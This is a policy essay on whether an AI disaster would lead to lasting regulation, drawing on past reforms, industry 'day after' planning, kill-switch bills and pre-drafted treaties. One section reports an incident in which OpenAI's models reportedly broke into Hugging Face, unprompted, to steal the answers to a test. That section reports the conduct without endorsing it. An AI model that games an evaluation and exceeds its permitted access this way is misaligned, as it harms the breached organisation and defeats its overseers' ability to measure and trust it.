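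The attack would be most likely to fail the test of turning people against AI development. Companies would argue, with some justification, that defenders need better AI. If a hostile state was responsible, the public would probably blame that state rather than the technology. The Colonial Pipeline attack is a good precedent. Within three weeks, the US government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines, and in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. These reforms were useful, but they regulated potential victims rather than attackers' tools.

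If the eight tests were independent and each had an 80% chance of success, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. But the tests are related, because a very destructive attack would be both more visceral and more surprising. Failing one test also may not prevent reform. The hole in the ozone layer discovered in 1985 had not visibly injured anyone, but two years later countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible.

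The tests also use a demanding definition of success. A cyberattack that led every hospital to install working backups would count as a failed warning shot because it would not slow the development of superintelligence, though someone more worried about hospital outages would consider it a success.

*Will there be warning shots?* gives another reason to doubt that a disaster would lead to lasting reform. A superintelligent system would not act so clumsily that people had time to stop it, so any survivable disaster will probably involve a weaker system. Developers could then blame the system's lack of intelligence and offer a smarter one as the solution. This is a reasonable prediction of what companies would say, but legislators might not believe them, especially if the company offering the smarter system had caused the disaster.

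### Support without a disaster

Some people who are just as worried about AI think strong rules could come without a disaster. They argue that many people have never paid attention to the case for such rules, rather than having rejected it. Smaller incidents, public statements by scientists and job losses could change that. They also think AI differs from other risks because it threatens politicians personally. A government can survive a nuclear accident in one province, but nobody would survive the worst outcomes of AI. Politicians who understood this might treat AI like the threat of war.

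There is good evidence that legislators can act without a disaster. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents, although no AI disaster had happened. But understanding a danger is not always enough. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed international control of nuclear weapons but could not agree on the details.

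The main objection is that people often change their beliefs because of what they have felt rather than what they have read, though realistic scenarios and films might have some of the same effect. It is also unclear whether argument can build support for expensive measures. The AI laws passed so far mostly require developers of advanced models to test, document and report. The EU's act also bans some products, such as systems that recognise emotions in workplaces and schools, but giving these up costs the industry far less than a limit on advanced models would. The Montreal Protocol imposed costs on manufacturers, but they were already developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas AI developers have no substitute for advanced models.

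Waiting for a disaster is a poor strategy. The disaster might never come, might kill many people, or might be too large to recover from. Most of the work that helps turn a disaster into reform, such as drafting laws and training experts, could also make reform possible without one.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested these ideas on a small scale. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking, although nobody had told them to. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI noticed only after someone had informed the FBI. The sources disagreed about whether the attack took hours or days. OpenAI had published reports on the incident by 1 September. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) urged all companies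 to rethink how they secure AI agents.

Safety researchers immediately called the incident a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Kahn and Forlini that it should make people take loss of control seriously. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK's AI Security Institute, pointed out that most AI rules do not cover models that developers use only internally. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, demanded mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.

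Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face asked for more regulation. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the government to support American open models, because Hugging Face had needed a Chinese one to analyse the attack. Axios reported that Sam Altman was in Washington the following week to argue for releasing OpenAI's latest model quickly. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarises an open letter that the two companies and more than 100 others published on 27 August. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and called for collective action on defence. The letter fits the prediction that a cyberattack would lead to more defence rather than less AI.

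Kahn and Forlini cite a report that the White House was already reviewing a plan for an AI industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar, with membership voluntary at first and compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. Like INPO, such a body would have the industry's expertise. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the United States has no equivalent regulator for advanced AI.

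Congress does not appear to have passed a law in response to the incident by early December 2026. The main changes were voluntary, such as Anthropic and OpenAI giving outside evaluators access in the autumn. President Trump's executive order on testing models dates from June, before the incident, and the European Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August, come from the 2024 AI Act.

In Kingdon's terms, the incident drew attention to a problem for which several solutions were available, but the politics were unfavourable because ordinary people lost no services and the president's party opposed heavy regulation. The incident may still matter later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that it might not lead to regulation by itself, but followed other alarming events, including the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. Three Mile Island also had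 little international effect until Chernobyl made its lessons useful.

### Company rehearsals and waiting bills

AI companies are preparing for the next policy window. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been working through the political consequences of a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it prepares for a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

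The executives mainly educate members of Congress. In October they thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Kingdon's theory implies that anyone with an interest in the outcome should prepare this way. This approach favors companies, because they can afford to keep lawyers and lobbyists ready for a policy window that may not open for years.

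Curi describes three kinds of bill that Congress could take up. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to pause advanced AI development. A third bill, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require advanced AI systems to have a kill switch, a way to shut them down in an emergency. The kill switch has support in both parties and from some companies, so it would probably have the best chance of passing quickly.

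A kill switch might also help least in the disaster that the executives expect. Experts have questioned whether anyone could switch off all AI systems, and a kill switch would not work on downloaded models. A ban or a pause would reach further, but it would not remove the models that people already have, and it would cost far more because much of the economy now depends on investment in AI.

The companies assumed in October that the Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and move fast against AI after a disaster. The Democrats won in November, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and President Trump could veto its bills until he leaves office in January 2029. A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties had cooperated in 2008 and during COVID-19. But both times they agreed most easily on spending money, and an AI ban would require them to stop companies from earning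 money from AI.

### Hasty and captured reform

A disaster can also produce bad laws. Nohrstedt and colleagues warn that politicians under pressure to act may adopt hasty and disproportionate measures to look determined. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. The government later used one section of the act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not allow the collection.

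People who already have a plan can use a disaster to carry it out, even if the plan has little to do with the disaster. *Will there be warning shots?* cites the US invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks and then justified partly by those attacks. It suggests that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if people in government were ready. It favours such a ban, but the comparison is worrying because a law with only a weak connection to the disaster may lose its legitimacy once the public looks at the evidence.

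Regulatory capture is a separate danger, because even a law drafted slowly and carefully can serve the companies it regulates. David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, accused the leading developers, Anthropic in particular, of wanting complicated safety rules that only they could follow. The concern is legitimate whatever the company's motives are. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million.

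But excluding the companies would create other problems, since they know the most about how their models fail. One way to limit capture is to let developers advise on technical tests while legislators decide who must take them. Exempting small developers would reduce the burden on start-ups, although a small company could still release a dangerous model. Legislators could also set an emergency law to expire after two years unless they renew it. This would remove some mistakes, but companies could wait for the public to lose interest.

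### Treaties drafted in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments draft treaties before a crisis and keep them ready. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties, wording and general approach to enforcement in advance. The rest would be separate modules, and governments could choose the ones that suit the crisis. For example, a module on AI-designed biological weapons could require countries to report threats, while a financial module would build on the Financial Stability Board's existing crisis arrangements. Countries would also agree on red lines, which are risks they all consider unacceptable. Crossing one would activate a module.

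One example of early drafting is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States and others had drafted a version years earlier, so countries could move quickly once they were politically ready. This supports the case for early drafting, but years of diplomacy, rather than a disaster, made the agreement possible. The Chernobyl treaties are a better example of reform after a disaster, because the IAEA's forgotten guidelines became binding law within five months of the accident.

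A draft saves time only if governments want an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the United States sees no reason to restrict its AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept outside inspectors having access to its companies' models. A disaster might change both positions, or harden them if each government suspected the other of causing it. It is therefore probably safest to start by drafting modules that require no inspections, such as a duty to warn other countries about an AI system that is spreading.

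The next disaster may also differ from the one the negotiators imagined. Modules reduce this problem, but a wrong draft could be worse than none if governments adopted it just because it was available. Poorer countries had little influence on the banking rules after 2008, even though the crisis hurt them too. Drafting in calm conditions gives them more time to take part, but only if richer governments invite them and help pay for the experts they need.

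### Reform by damaged institutions

All the successful reforms above came from institutions that the disasters had left intact. Congress could still meet after Three Mile Island and the 2008 crisis, and Chernobyl did not harm the IAEA's offices in Vienna. If an AI disaster disabled parliaments and regulators, public demand for reform might peak while nobody could enact reforms.

In the earlier example, support for the invented law stayed above 50% for eight months. If parliament could not meet for the first six of those months, a law that takes six months to write and pass would arrive after a year, too late. A finished draft that needed only a month of debate would still pass. The public might stay interested for longer if services were still failing, but legislators would then have more urgent work.

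Wanner similarly found that an effective government made improvement more likely, but that this advantage shrank as disasters became more frequent. He suggests that repeated disasters overburden the government, and that very deadly ones may too. His data cover natural hazards, so they are limited evidence about software failures, but a ministry struggling to restore payments would have just as little time for a new AI law.

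Haiti attempted reform with a damaged government after the 2010 earthquake. The authorities had to postpone the parliamentary elections planned for February, and in May the terms of the lower house and a third of the senate expired, so the country had no full parliament when foreign money and attention were greatest. Foreign engineers later helped write a national building code, but few local governments had the inspectors to enforce it.

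Outsiders sometimes write rules that last. In February 1946, American officials occupying Japan drafted a new constitution in little more than a week. The Japanese parliament debated and amended the draft, and the constitution has not changed since it took effect in 1947. But the United States controlled the country and had planned the occupation during the war. After an AI disaster, no foreign government would have such control, and AI companies might be the outsiders best prepared to offer a draft.

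A country can make it easier for its legislators to act. US law requires states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives are vacant. This would help if members had died, but not if they were alive but unable to travel or communicate. A parliament could plan for that by agreeing on a second meeting place and a way to verify votes without the usual networks.

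A parliament with half its members missing could pass a law drafted before the disaster that the full parliament would have rejected. Fewer journalists and campaigners would be able to examine it, and the courts might be closed. An emergency AI law passed in these conditions should therefore expire soon after the full parliament can meet again, unless its members vote to keep it.
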